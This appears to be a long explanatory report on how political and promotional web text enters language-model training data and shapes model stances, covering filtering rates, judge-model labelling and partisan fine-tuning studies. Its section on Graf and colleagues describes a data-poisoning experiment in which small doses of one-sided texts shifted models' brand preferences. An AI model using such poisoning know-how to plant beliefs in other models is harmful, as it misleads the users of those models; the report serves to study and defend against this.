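Developers discard most of what they crawl. Graf and colleagues measured how often comments remain after this filtering, to learn whether a propaganda campaign could reach a model through them. They looked for comment sections in pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release, then replaced the comments in saved copies of those pages with test comments averaging 37.5 words. They ran the copies through the public tools used to build Dolma 3 and posted nothing on live websites.

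The table applies their rates to 100,000 crawled pages. Each percentage is a share of the pages left by the previous step.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

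The last three rates multiply to about 5.5%, so the whole estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13% of crawled pages.

Extraction software first tries to separate a saved page's readable text from its code, menus and links. It dropped more than a quarter of the test comments. Adverts are lost far more often, because advertising software usually loads them in a separate frame after the page opens. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots in the crawl. A corpus can therefore include the comments under an article about abortion but not a campaign group's advert beside them.

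The rule-based filters are crude but remove the most pages. They reject pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols or repeated phrases. The language filter then keeps only pages that contain at least two common English words, such as "the", and that a small classifier rates as more than 65% likely to be in English. Many of the pages that fail this step are in other languages, and a developer building a Spanish or Polish model would keep a different set.

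Next, a quality classifier scores the page, and the score must exceed a threshold set for the page's topic. The threshold for a page with a comment on abortion could therefore differ depending on whether the comment appears under a health article or a political one. The classifier doesn't check facts. In one test, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored well above the threshold for its topic.

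All these filters judge whole pages, so a hostile comment can pass because it sits under a well-written article, and a thoughtful one can be removed because the rest of the page is spammy. This may be why Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the pass rates of their test comments (5.5%) and the original ones (7.2%). The 7.2% figure is more relevant to ordinary public comments, and using it would raise the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.18%.

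Deduplication removes repeated documents so that a model isn't trained on the same page hundreds of times. It did not affect the test comments because the software compared whole documents. For the same reason, it would not remove a slogan that thousands of people had posted under different articles.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini do this in the style of Wikipedia, a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65% of the documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1%. Rewriting might therefore turn an angry comment about abortion into calm, encyclopedic prose that keeps its claim. A model trained on that text would have fewer clues that the claim came from one side of an argument. However, nobody tested this with political comments.

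### How much the estimate covers

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is useful for scale, but the comment figure is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while the Wikipedia figure is a share of the finished corpus. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, roughly 2.4% of the finished documents would contain comments (3.4% × 71.9%).

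Counting documents also overstates the amount of comment text. A long article counts even if only one two-sentence comment survives beneath it, whereas a Wikipedia document is entirely Wikipedia text. The estimate covers comments on every subject and doesn't measure how many are about politics, or abortion in particular.

The 3.4% is itself uncertain. The paper reports a scan of 181,857 pages from 200 crawl files, but its breakdown by comment platform lists 372,883 pages with comments from only 100 files. The two numbers can't describe the same count, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Any error in the 3.4% also affects the final estimate.

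Graf and colleagues list other limits. Large developers run their own crawlers, which may visit different sites or visit more often. The test used one set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser. The method detects comment sections from a page's saved code, so it can't detect protections on the website's server that would stop automated posting. That limit matters for propaganda but not for comments that real people have already left. The estimate also excludes licensed Reddit data and X's in-house data.

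### Reddit votes as a measure of quality

Reddit has also influenced corpora that contain few of its posts, because developers have used its votes to choose which other web pages to include. For GPT-2, a 2019 predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI wanted pages that people had found worthwhile, so it collected those linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 "karma" (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). This produced about 45 million links. After removing duplicates and cleaning the text, OpenAI had a corpus of just over 8 million documents, which it called WebText.

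WebText contained the pages that Reddit users linked to, so it could include a news report on an abortion ban without the users' argument about it. A link needed a score of only 3, which a small anti-abortion forum could give it about as easily as a large abortion-rights one. The selection probably depended more on who posted links, and Reddit's users at the time were younger and more often male than the American public.

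OpenAI used the same method for GPT-3 in 2020. An enlarged WebText made up about 4% of the text available for training, but OpenAI sampled it more often than the rest, so it supplied 22% of the text used in training. OpenAI also trained a classifier to pick out pages from Common Crawl that resembled WebText, books and Wikipedia. Reddit users' preferences therefore also affected the selection of pages that none of them had linked to.

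DCLM, released in 2024 by a large group of academic and industry researchers, made more direct use of Reddit's text. Its quality filter is a simple classifier based on words and short phrases. The developers trained it to distinguish ordinary web pages from two kinds of good example: answers to instructions, many written by AI models, and highly rated posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations of difficult things. They then kept about the top tenth of the pages it scored.

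A filter like this probably favours patient explanation over angry argument, which would remove some of the most hostile abortion content. It wouldn't necessarily remove one-sided content, because an advocacy group can explain its position in friendly, well-organised prose, and training a classifier on friendly explanations doesn't teach it to penalise such prose. Researchers can check whether such filters favour the left or the right by measuring the make-up of the finished corpus directly.

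Developers have also used votes to decide which Reddit comments to keep. When the Allen Institute added the Pushshift archive to the first version of its Dolma dataset, it dropped comments with fewer than three votes, partly because low scores tend to go with heated exchanges. This may well make the text calmer, but people also downvote opinions they dislike, so in a community that leans heavily one way the rule would tend to keep the majority's comments and drop the dissenters'.

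### Whether a small amount of text changes a model

Graf and colleagues then tested whether text of this kind affects a model trained on it. They used rival companies, not political issues: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short question-and-answer texts that favoured one company, citing reasons such as safety or cost. They put 40 of these into the training data and kept the other 20 for testing.

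The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The promotional texts made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens, which are words or word fragments. To test a model, the researchers checked whether it assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the two names swapped. Models trained without the promotional texts did so 51% to 57% of the time.

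The table shows, in percentage points, how much each dose raised that preference compared with a model of the same size trained on none of the texts. The post-training used example conversations with no promotional content.

| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | After post-training, 0.001% | After post-training, 0.01% | After post-training, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
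| 65M | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Very little promotional text was enough to shift the base models' preferences. Even at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000, the largest model's preference rose by 11.2 points. The lowest dose affected large models more than small ones, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the researchers gave each model training text in proportion to its size. At the same percentage, the 1.3B model was trained on about 20 times as much promotional text as the 65M model.

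Post-training removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At 1.3B parameters and the highest dose, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The remaining shift at that size barely varied with the dose, although the highest dose contained a hundred times as much promotional text as the lowest. If the texts had caused the remaining shift, more text would probably have caused a larger one, so some of those two or three points may be noise.

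The format of the texts also made some difference. The results in the table come from texts laid out like a chat transcript, with a label for each speaker. Graf and colleagues also tried a version without labels, which looks more like an ordinary comment. At 1.3B and the highest dose, this version moved the base model by 18.2 points and the post-trained model by −0.3. They tested all the post-trained models in a chat format, though, so the change of format may explain part of that drop.

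Ordinary political comment about abortion would probably move a base model less than the same amount of this promotional text did. The promotional texts all took one side, while a real corpus contains many arguments from both camps. They were also extremely repetitive. At the highest dose, the 1.3B model read about 52 million tokens of promotion for each pair, all from the same 40 short texts. Political slogans repeat a lot, but most people who argue about abortion online use at least some words of their own.

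The results after post-training are also hard to generalise. A preference between two car makers might fade for reasons that don't apply to a moral position that appears in millions of documents. The largest model in the test is also tiny by current standards, and its post-training lacked the later stage in which developers reward some answers over others, which is when they would normally teach a chatbot how to handle a question about abortion.

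### Proposed remedies

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the article above them. The extraction software could remove comments or put them through their own quality filter. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can comment without an account, and compare saved copies of a page over time to see what visitors have added. Websites could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and flagging repetitive comments.

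Removing every comment would be the simplest of these measures, but on political topics the corpus would keep articles and advocacy groups' own pages while losing much of what ordinary people wrote in reply. A separate filter for comments would keep more of these replies, but someone would have to decide what counts as a good comment about abortion, and a filter that selected for calm prose would favour people who can discuss the subject calmly.

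## How closely models match the political balance of their training data

Researchers have a judge model label a sample of the filtered corpus to estimate which political side wrote more of it, since the filtering steps don't show this. They then compare the result with the answers of models trained on that corpus. They can do this directly only where the developer has published the corpus, so the best evidence concerns open models such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and not the models behind ChatGPT or Grok.

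### How researchers measure a corpus

The broader of two such comparisons, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, covers six datasets. Four come from OLMo 3's training data: the main pretraining corpus (Dolma 3), a smaller corpus used late in pretraining (Dolmino 3), and two post-training sets, one of example answers and one of paired better and worse answers. The other two are RefinedWeb and the Pile, older pretraining corpora that other developers used.

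The researchers start with a random sample because a whole corpus is too large to label. For OLMo 2, the previous version, they draw about 300,000 documents from 22 terabytes of pretraining text. A judge model labels each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. A judge also labels stance on eight policy issues, such as whether a document supports or opposes tighter limits on migration. The researchers then question the models on the same eight issues and calculate the correlation between the models' scores and the documents' scores.

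The score for a corpus on one issue is its corpus stance:

corpus stance = (support − oppose) / (support + oppose)

Here "support" and "oppose" are the numbers of documents on each side. The result ranges from −1 to +1, like the stance score for a chatbot, but it excludes neutral documents instead of counting them as 0. The table shows the results for OLMo 2, calculated from the study's counts.

| Issue | Pretraining documents for | Pretraining documents against | Corpus stance, pretraining | Corpus stance, example answers |
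|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 1,513 | 376 | +0.60 | +0.94 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality, LGBTQ+ rights) | 4,219 | 1,137 | +0.58 | +0.94 |
| Expanded social welfare | 1,427 | 438 | +0.53 | +0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | 859 | 534 | +0.23 | +0.71 |
| Law and order | 1,310 | 1,774 | −0.15 | −0.39 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 413 | 588 | −0.17 | −0.67 |
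| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | 681 | 2,134 | −0.52 | −0.42 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 363 | 1,289 | −0.56 | −0.53 |

The pretraining text leans left on all eight issues, though only slightly on policing and migration. The example answers are more one-sided on six of them. But some of those scores are based on very few documents. The +0.71 for foreign policy comes from 72 documents on one side and 12 on the other, out of more than 190,000.

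Abortion isn't one of the eight issues. "Liberal society" comes closest, but the definition given to the judge doesn't mention abortion, so its +0.58 is weak evidence of how the corpus treats abortion law.

### More left-leaning text than right-leaning

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.28. About 5.4% of documents in the pretraining corpora and 2.5% in the post-training data are political.

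These figures depend on how well the judges recognise a political leaning. The researchers tested two judges, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, on 2,923 news articles whose leaning was already labelled, and each got about 70% right. Both judges found only half of the left-leaning articles, against 73% (Qwen) and 68% (Gemma) of the right-leaning ones, and labelled most of the articles they missed as neutral. The researchers therefore counted a document as partisan if either judge did, which should catch more of the documents that a single judge would miss.

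If the judges make the same mistakes on web pages, the real surplus of left-leaning text is larger than reported. Sakhawat and colleagues found roughly the opposite error, in which models labelled neutral news as left-leaning. A judge's bias evidently depends on the model and the task, so testing one judge is a poor way to predict another's bias.

False positives are harder to rule out. Qwen labelled about 10% of the neutral news articles as partisan. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because it labelled only about 5% of pretraining documents as partisan, and much of the neutral text has nothing to do with politics (Python exercises and arithmetic problems are two of the biggest groups). But neutral pages are so numerous that even a 1% error rate would produce more than a sixth of all the partisan labels.

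The researchers also counted documents from news outlets with a known leaning, a check that needs no judge. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and right-leaning outlets 0.20%, so the left-leaning share of these documents was about 85%. That share was 86% in RefinedWeb and 80% in Dolmino 3.

The list of outlets contains more left-leaning than right-leaning ones. In the first version of the study, the researchers corrected for this by giving each outlet on the rarer side more weight, which reduced the left's share of OLMo 2's pretraining corpus from 84% to 59%. The 84% figure describes the text the model was trained on, but the 59% figure is a better guide to whether crawling and filtering favour one side's outlets. Most of the surplus of left-leaning news text seems to come from the larger number of left-leaning outlets, leaving a smaller part that crawling and filtering could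 explain.

### Abortion in the training text

The six-dataset study also grouped the partisan documents by topic. One topic's most typical words include "abortion", "child", "punishment", "crime" and "court". In Dolmino 3, the Pile and OLMo 3's example answers, this topic is among the 20 most common for right-leaning documents but not for left-leaning ones. In Dolma 3, it is among the top 20 for both. The topic mixes abortion law with criminal justice and child abuse, so it can't show how many documents oppose abortion.

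*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined abortion rights directly, as one of 15 topics in C4, an older corpus of web pages that Google used for several models. It found strong progressive leanings on abortion rights, gender equality and LGBTQ rights. This is compatible with the topic groups, because right-leaning writers could devote a larger share of their writing to abortion and still produce less text on it than supporters of abortion rights.

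The two studies agree less well on economics. *From Data to Model in Bias* found C4 fairly balanced on economic topics, whereas the table above shows three documents against free-market policy for every one in favour. The studies used different corpora, topics and judges, any of which could explain the discrepancy. In the C4 study, language models labelled text while playing people with different political views, which may even out a judge's own slant. But a model's portrayal of how a conservative reads an article also comes from its training data.

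### Comparing the corpus with the model's answers

The six-dataset study tested the models on 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. The researchers worded each statement in six ways, including a negation and a reversal, and paired each wording with 12 different instructions. They collected 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 answers per statement.

A model's stance on one statement is r = (A − D)/(A + D), where A and D are the numbers of times it agreed and disagreed. To get its stance on a policy, the researchers average across the relevant statements but give more weight to the consistent answers:

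policy stance = Σ |r| × (a × r) / Σ |r|

The value a is +1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. Suppose a model has r = 0.6 on one supportive statement and gives mixed answers on another, with r = 0.1. A plain average would be 0.35, but the weighted average is (0.36 + 0.01)/0.7, or about 0.53. The weighting keeps mixed answers on some statements from hiding clear positions on others, but it also overstates how consistently the model takes a side.

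The researchers then calculated a Pearson correlation between each model's eight policy stances and those of its training data. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation averaged 0.88 across models and datasets.

Models already match the political balance of their training data before post-training. The OLMo 2 base model's stances correlated at 0.88 with those in its main pretraining corpus. After further training on example answers, the model's stances correlated at 0.93 with those answers. The base models answered much less consistently than the finished models, so their positions were weak, but they mostly leaned the same way. The researchers infer that pretraining plays the primary role in a model's political leaning, but acknowledge that they haven't isolated the effect of each stage.

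The exception was Pythia, an older base model trained on the Pile, whose correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant. Its answers were particularly inconsistent. In the first version of the study, its correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.82 for Falcon 2, which was trained largely on RefinedWeb. The stances in the Pile and RefinedWeb are almost identical on the eight issues, so something else must explain the gap between the two models.

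### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used narrower questions than the eight broad policies and added a comparison with public opinion. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases from an existing survey in which at least 1,500 people per case had said which of two positions they agreed with. They put the same choices to eight models, 30 times per case, using six versions of the prompt.

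The researchers searched five public training corpora for documents containing keywords from each case. Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the court's decision) to 5 (strongly for it). The researchers converted the average rating for each case to a number between 0 and 1 to compare it with the share of survey respondents, or of a model's answers, that supported the decision.

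Two of the cases concern abortion. In *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020), the court struck down a Louisiana law that required doctors who performed abortions to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), it upheld a federal ban on a procedure that the law calls "partial-birth abortion". The survey shows why a single abortion score can mislead:

| Case | Outcome | All respondents agreeing | Democrats agreeing | Republicans agreeing |
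|---|---|---|---|---|
| *June Medical* | Restriction struck down | 57% | 74% | 37% |
| *Gonzales* | Ban upheld | 55% | 38% | 79% |

Majorities agreed with both decisions, although one removed a restriction and the other kept one. For *June Medical*, Xu and colleagues rated 185 documents from Dolma at an average of 3.60, slightly on the abortion-rights side of the midpoint. Converted linearly to the 0–1 scale, that average would be 0.65, between the views of the whole public and those of Democrats.

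Only two of the eight models, both versions of OLMo, had been trained on exactly the corpus they were compared with. Across the 32 cases, their answers correlated with that corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63. The relationship is clear, but a straight line accounts for 32% to 40% of the variation between cases (the square of each correlation), so more than half has some other explanation.

Most models' answers didn't correlate significantly with public opinion, whether among all respondents, Democrats or Republicans. The two exceptions were Llama-3-70B, whose answers correlated with Democrats' opinions, and T0, an older model from the BigScience research project, whose answers correlated with the opinions of respondents as a whole.

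Xu and colleagues found that six of the eight models correlated with Dolma and with two other corpora. One of the six was GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The OLMo result would be stronger evidence that models match their training data if the models had correlated only with their own corpora.

### The Williams test

Llama-3-70B correlated with RedPajama, an open corpus similar to its training data, at 0.53 and with Democratic respondents at 0.48. With only 32 cases, a few different answers could reverse the order of the two correlations, so the gap does not establish that the model is closer to its training data than to Democrats.

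An ordinary test for comparing two correlations assumes that they come from separate data. These two share the same 32 sets of answers from Llama, so a quirk in those answers affects both. The Williams test allows for this by including a third correlation, between the corpus and the Democrats. Call the model 1, the corpus 2 and the Democrats 3, and let n be the number of cases. The standard formula is:

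t = (r₁₂ − r₁₃) × √[ (n − 1)(1 + r₂₃) / ( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁₂ + r₁₃)²(1 − r₂₃)³ ) ]

K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃

With 32 cases, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if t is above about 2.05 or below −2.05. If the corpus and the Democrats correlate at 0.5, K is 0.49 and t is about 0.33. Even if they correlate at 0.9, t is only 0.71. Assuming the 0.5 correlation, Llama's correlation with Democrats would have had to be about 0.2, instead of 0.48, for the difference to be significant.

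Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between Llama-3-70B's correlation with the training corpora and its correlation with the human groups. For GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo, the correlation with three of the corpora was significantly stronger than with the human groups. Their conclusion that models match their training data more closely than they match the public therefore holds for some of the models they tested but remains open for others.

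### Disagreement about post-training data

Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's answers and its post-training data, while the six-dataset study found correlations above 0.9 for OLMo 2. The difference probably has more to do with the amount of data than with the models.

Studies that ask narrow questions need documents on the same narrow subjects, and post-training datasets contain few of them. Xu and colleagues found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in OLMo's example answers, and for only 10 in its preference data. With 10 cases, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant. The six-dataset study asked about subjects as broad as social welfare, so it had documents for every issue, but its result is also inconclusive because it has only eight data points.

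The direction of influence is also less clear in post-training, because developers often use language models to write the answers in post-training datasets. A new model's political leanings may then match those of its post-training data partly because an older model with similar leanings wrote the data.

### What a high correlation can and can't establish

The correlation of 0.88 is based on only eight issues, so it is imprecise. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.98, and with so few issues any correlation below 0.71 would not be statistically significant. The calculation also treats the issues as independent, but people and texts that favour more welfare spending also tend to favour more environmental protection, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

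The left-right pattern alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose a model took the left-leaning side of all eight issues with equal strength, scoring +1 on the first four in the table and −1 on the rest. Its scores would not reflect which positions were common in the corpus and which were marginal, yet their correlation with OLMo 2's pretraining stances would still be 0.93. The reported correlations are therefore good evidence that models and corpora lean the same way on each issue, but poor evidence that models reproduce the finer balance of positions within each issue.

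The corpora are also hard to tell apart, because the stances of the four pretraining corpora in the revised study correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates with one corpus at 0.88, and a second corpus correlates with the first at 0.96, then the model's correlation with the second must lie between 0.71 and 0.98. Researchers would find a fairly strong match even if they compared the model with the wrong corpus, so they cannot use these correlations to identify which corpus shaped a model's stances. The similarity between corpora could also explain why models from rival developers have similar leanings.

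Both studies also use language models to label the documents, and those models were trained on much the same web text. If a model labels left-leaning claims as neutral fact, the corpus will look more moderate than it is. In Xu and colleagues' study, Llama-3-70B both labelled the documents and was one of the eight models under test. Its ratings correlated with a human annotator's at 0.68, while the ratings of two people who labelled a smaller sample correlated at 0.76. The model therefore agreed with a person nearly as well as two people agreed with each other. This suggests that its labels are accurate in general, but a few dozen documents can't rule out a political bias on particular subjects.

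Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, told models which party had made each of a set of political statements, asked them to label the statements as positive, negative or neutral, and found that the party's name changed the labels. People given the same task were biased only by the names of extreme parties, but the models were also biased by the names of centre-left and centre-right parties. A document about abortion that names a party or a well-known politician could bias a model used as a judge in the same way.

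Changing the judge, the model that labels stance, can also change the results for a corpus. The first version of the six-dataset study used an older Llama model as judge and reported that OLMo 2's pretraining text opposed an open foreign policy while the models supported it. The revised version used newer judges, and its counts give OLMo 2's text a score of +0.23, on the same side as the models. The subjects also didn't match, because the questionnaire was mostly about the European Union and the documents were mostly about the Middle East, Ukraine and US policy.

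Even perfect labels would not establish why a model matches its corpus. It might have learned the balance from the corpus, or its developer's later choices might have happened to push it the same way. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, give good reason to take the second possibility seriously. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions by asking which country had acted more justifiably in invented disputes between pairs of countries.

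Six of the seven base models were close to neutral, including Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which the researchers describe as trained mainly on Chinese-language text. The post-trained version of Qwen 2.5 favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Someone who had seen only that version and its Chinese pretraining data might reasonably have attributed the preference to the data.

Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have preferences that their multiple-choice test doesn't detect. Their scenarios also concern conflicts between countries, and domestic issues such as abortion could work differently. The six-dataset study did find weak leanings in base models on domestic policy. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the training text and see whether the model's answers also change.

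### Where social media fits in

These corpus studies measure the politics of web pages in general, including news reports, blogs, legal commentary and advocacy groups' sites, and none of them separates social media posts from other text. Graf and colleagues looked specifically at public comments and estimated how many remain after filtering, but they did not estimate which side the comments take.

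The samples probably include some social media posts. The first version of Dolma included Reddit text, so Xu and colleagues' searches could have returned Reddit arguments about the *June Medical* case. But their keywords included the names of the parties, "June Medical Services" and "Russo", which are much more common in news and legal writing than in ordinary posts about abortion.

A language model labelled the largest group of neutral documents in the six-dataset study "Casual Conversation Replies". This group made up about 15% of the neutral text examined, and some of it may come from forums and comment sections. If so, much of what people write to each other online either has no recognisable political leaning or has one that the judges missed. The researchers tested their left-right judges on news articles, which are longer and more explicit than most posts. A judge that misses half of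 the left-leaning articles might do worse with a sarcastic one-line reply, such as a vaccine sceptic's "my body, my choice".

The six-dataset study has a particular problem with Falcon 2, because it compared the model only with RefinedWeb, which consists of web pages. Falcon 2's developer also trained it on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology forum, so the corpus side of the comparison leaves out any influence from the forum text.

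Researchers could measure social media's influence more directly by labelling each document's source as well as its stance. The first version of Dolma stores its Reddit text separately, so they could compare the balance of stances on abortion in Reddit posts with the balance in web pages. They would first need to compare the judge's stance labels with human labels on real posts, including ironic ones.

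## What happens when a model is trained on partisan text

Researchers test whether partisan text changes a model's answers by training separate copies of one model on text from different political camps and asking each copy the same questions. The copies start out identical, so a consistent difference between their answers must come from the text. The correlations between corpora and models in the six-dataset study, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), can't establish that the text caused the models' answers.

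### Continued pretraining and fine-tuning

Researchers can train a model on partisan text in two ways. In continued pretraining, the model still learns to predict the next word, but in a new corpus such as a collection of Republicans' tweets. In fine-tuning in the narrow sense, it trains on instructions paired with answers, such as a request for a conservative view of immigration followed by a tweet that expresses one. Continued pretraining is closer to the way posts usually enter a chatbot's training. Many papers call both methods "fine-tuning", so readers can't tell from the term alone which one the researchers used.

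Both methods differ from ordinary training on a corpus with a small share of partisan text. A copy's extra training may consist only of one party's tweets, whereas an ordinary corpus would mix them with recipes, news reports and the other party's replies. The partisan text also comes late in these experiments, and late text tends to affect a model more than early text because later adjustments partly overwrite earlier ones. Graf and colleagues avoided this problem in their brand-preference experiment by including the promotional texts in the original training, but those texts weren't political.

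These experiments therefore show that partisan text can change a model's answers, but they probably overstate how much the same posts would change a commercial chatbot.

### Copies trained on each party's tweets

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2 on Republicans' tweets and another on Democrats'. They classified users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. Each copy was trained for ten passes over about 4.76 million tweets, posted from January 2019 to April 2020.

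The test used 30 people and groups that Americans had rated in a survey in April 2020, including Joe Biden, feminists and big business. Each copy completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier labelled the completions as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers averaged each copy's labels and used the two averages to predict which party's supporters had given the higher rating. The predictions were right for about 29 of the 30 (97%). Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of them, so always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70%.

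The copies also differed in how they continued "Dr. Fauci is a". The Republican copy's most probable next word was "liar", at 3.0%, and the Democratic copy's was "hero", at 10.4%. But "hero" was also the Republican copy's third most probable word, at 2.1%, so the training had changed the probabilities without removing the other side's view.

Other methods did nearly as well. Jiang and colleagues got 28 of the 30 items right by searching the tweets for each name and averaging the sentiment of the results. GPT-3 Curie, a larger model with no extra partisan training, also got 28 right when the prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". It had evidently learned a good deal about both parties' views from its ordinary training data.

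The GPT-2 copies had also memorised much of their training text. Between 65% and 70% of their completions of the most successful prompt appeared in the training tweets. Jiang and colleagues suggest making fewer passes through the data to reduce repetition. Their score also does not account for the size of a difference, and none of the 30 items concerns abortion.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) compared the effects of training models on left- and right-leaning text from news outlets and Reddit. They found that the models' political leanings reinforced the polarisation in their training corpora and affected hate speech and misinformation detectors built on the models. Partisan text could therefore influence how a platform moderates posts as well as how a chatbot answers.

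### A test with abortion tweets

He, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, tested a model on abortion directly. They reused Jiang and colleagues' tweets but trained a single model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, on both parties' text. Each training example paired an instruction, such as a request for a liberal perspective on Congress, with a real tweet. This is fine-tuning in the narrow sense, and the resulting model could write for either side on request.

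The researchers then had the model write 1,000 liberal and 1,000 conservative texts on each of five abortion issues, the same five frames that Rao and colleagues had studied. GPT-3.5 labelled each text's stance towards the issue as positive, neutral or negative. He and colleagues compared these labels with those of real abortion tweets from 2022, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

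D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the model's texts with a given label and qᵢ is the share of real tweets with that label. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more. If 80% of the model's texts were positive, 10% neutral and 10% negative, while the real tweets were 50% positive, 30% neutral and 20% negative, the divergence would be about 0.20.

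| Issue | Liberal, before training | Liberal, after training | Conservative, before training | Conservative, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Bodily autonomy | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Fetal personhood | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Women's health | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Exceptions to bans | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Training on partisan tweets mostly made the match worse. For conservatives, the match worsened on four of the five issues and improved on none. The pattern was similar for a small set of tweets by members of Congress that included abortion as a topic. With these tweets, the divergence on abortion fell from 1.08 to 0.52 for liberals but rose from 0.54 to 1.09 for conservatives.

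The training tweets may be part of the reason. They end two years before the draft *Dobbs* opinion leaked and cover politics in general, so the model may have had few examples of the arguments people were making in 2022. The stance labels also depend on what counts as the target, since a text can be positive about women's health and still oppose legal abortion.

The trained model was much better at matching the emotions in real tweets. On fetal personhood, for instance, the divergence between the emotions in its liberal texts and those in real liberal tweets fell from 2.33 to 0.27. But He and colleagues also checked whether the model got the direction of each partisan difference right, such as which side expressed more fear, and on four of the five issues its accuracy fell after training. The model had apparently learned how emotional abortion tweets are without learning which side expresses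 which emotion.

Every request in this experiment named a side, so the results don't show whether training on partisan tweets would change a model's answer to a question that names no side, such as "Should abortion be legal?" A model could get better at imitating both camps without changing its default answer.

### Removing warm and hostile sentences

A partisan tweet can take a position, praise the writer's own side and attack the other side. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues examined the praise and the attacks, which psychologists call in-group solidarity and out-group hostility.

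To measure solidarity and hostility, the researchers had each model write 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are". A classifier labelled each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Solidarity is the ratio of the odds of a positive sentence after "We are" to the odds after "They are". Hostility is the ratio of the odds of a negative sentence after "They are" to the odds after "We are". A ratio of 1 means no difference.

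Most models favoured "we" without any partisan training. Across 56 models, the ratios were 1.93 for solidarity and 2.15 for hostility. Human-written sentences from four web corpora had ratios of 1.68 and 1.70, so the models could have learned much of this from ordinary text.

The researchers then continued the pretraining of twelve models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on the tweets that Jiang and colleagues had collected. The largest had 3 billion parameters, and each went through the tweets only once, which leaves less room for memorisation than ten passes. Both ratios rose sharply:

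| Measure | Before partisan training | After partisan training |
|---|---|---|
| In-group solidarity | 1.86 | 4.61 |
| Out-group hostility | 1.83 | 6.50 |

Hu and colleagues describe the last figure as a 550% increase in likelihood, but it is a ratio of odds, and the change in probability is smaller. If 20% of a model's "We are" sentences are negative (odds of 0.25), a ratio of 1.83 means that about 31% of its "They are" sentences are negative, and a ratio of 6.50 means that about 62% are, so the hostile share still doubles.

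Before training on partisan tweets, the smallest GPT-2 model gave bland completions to "They are". After training on Republicans' tweets, it completed the phrase with "the evil Democrats who have failed America". A copy trained on Democrats' tweets completed it with "just as despicable as Trump supporters".

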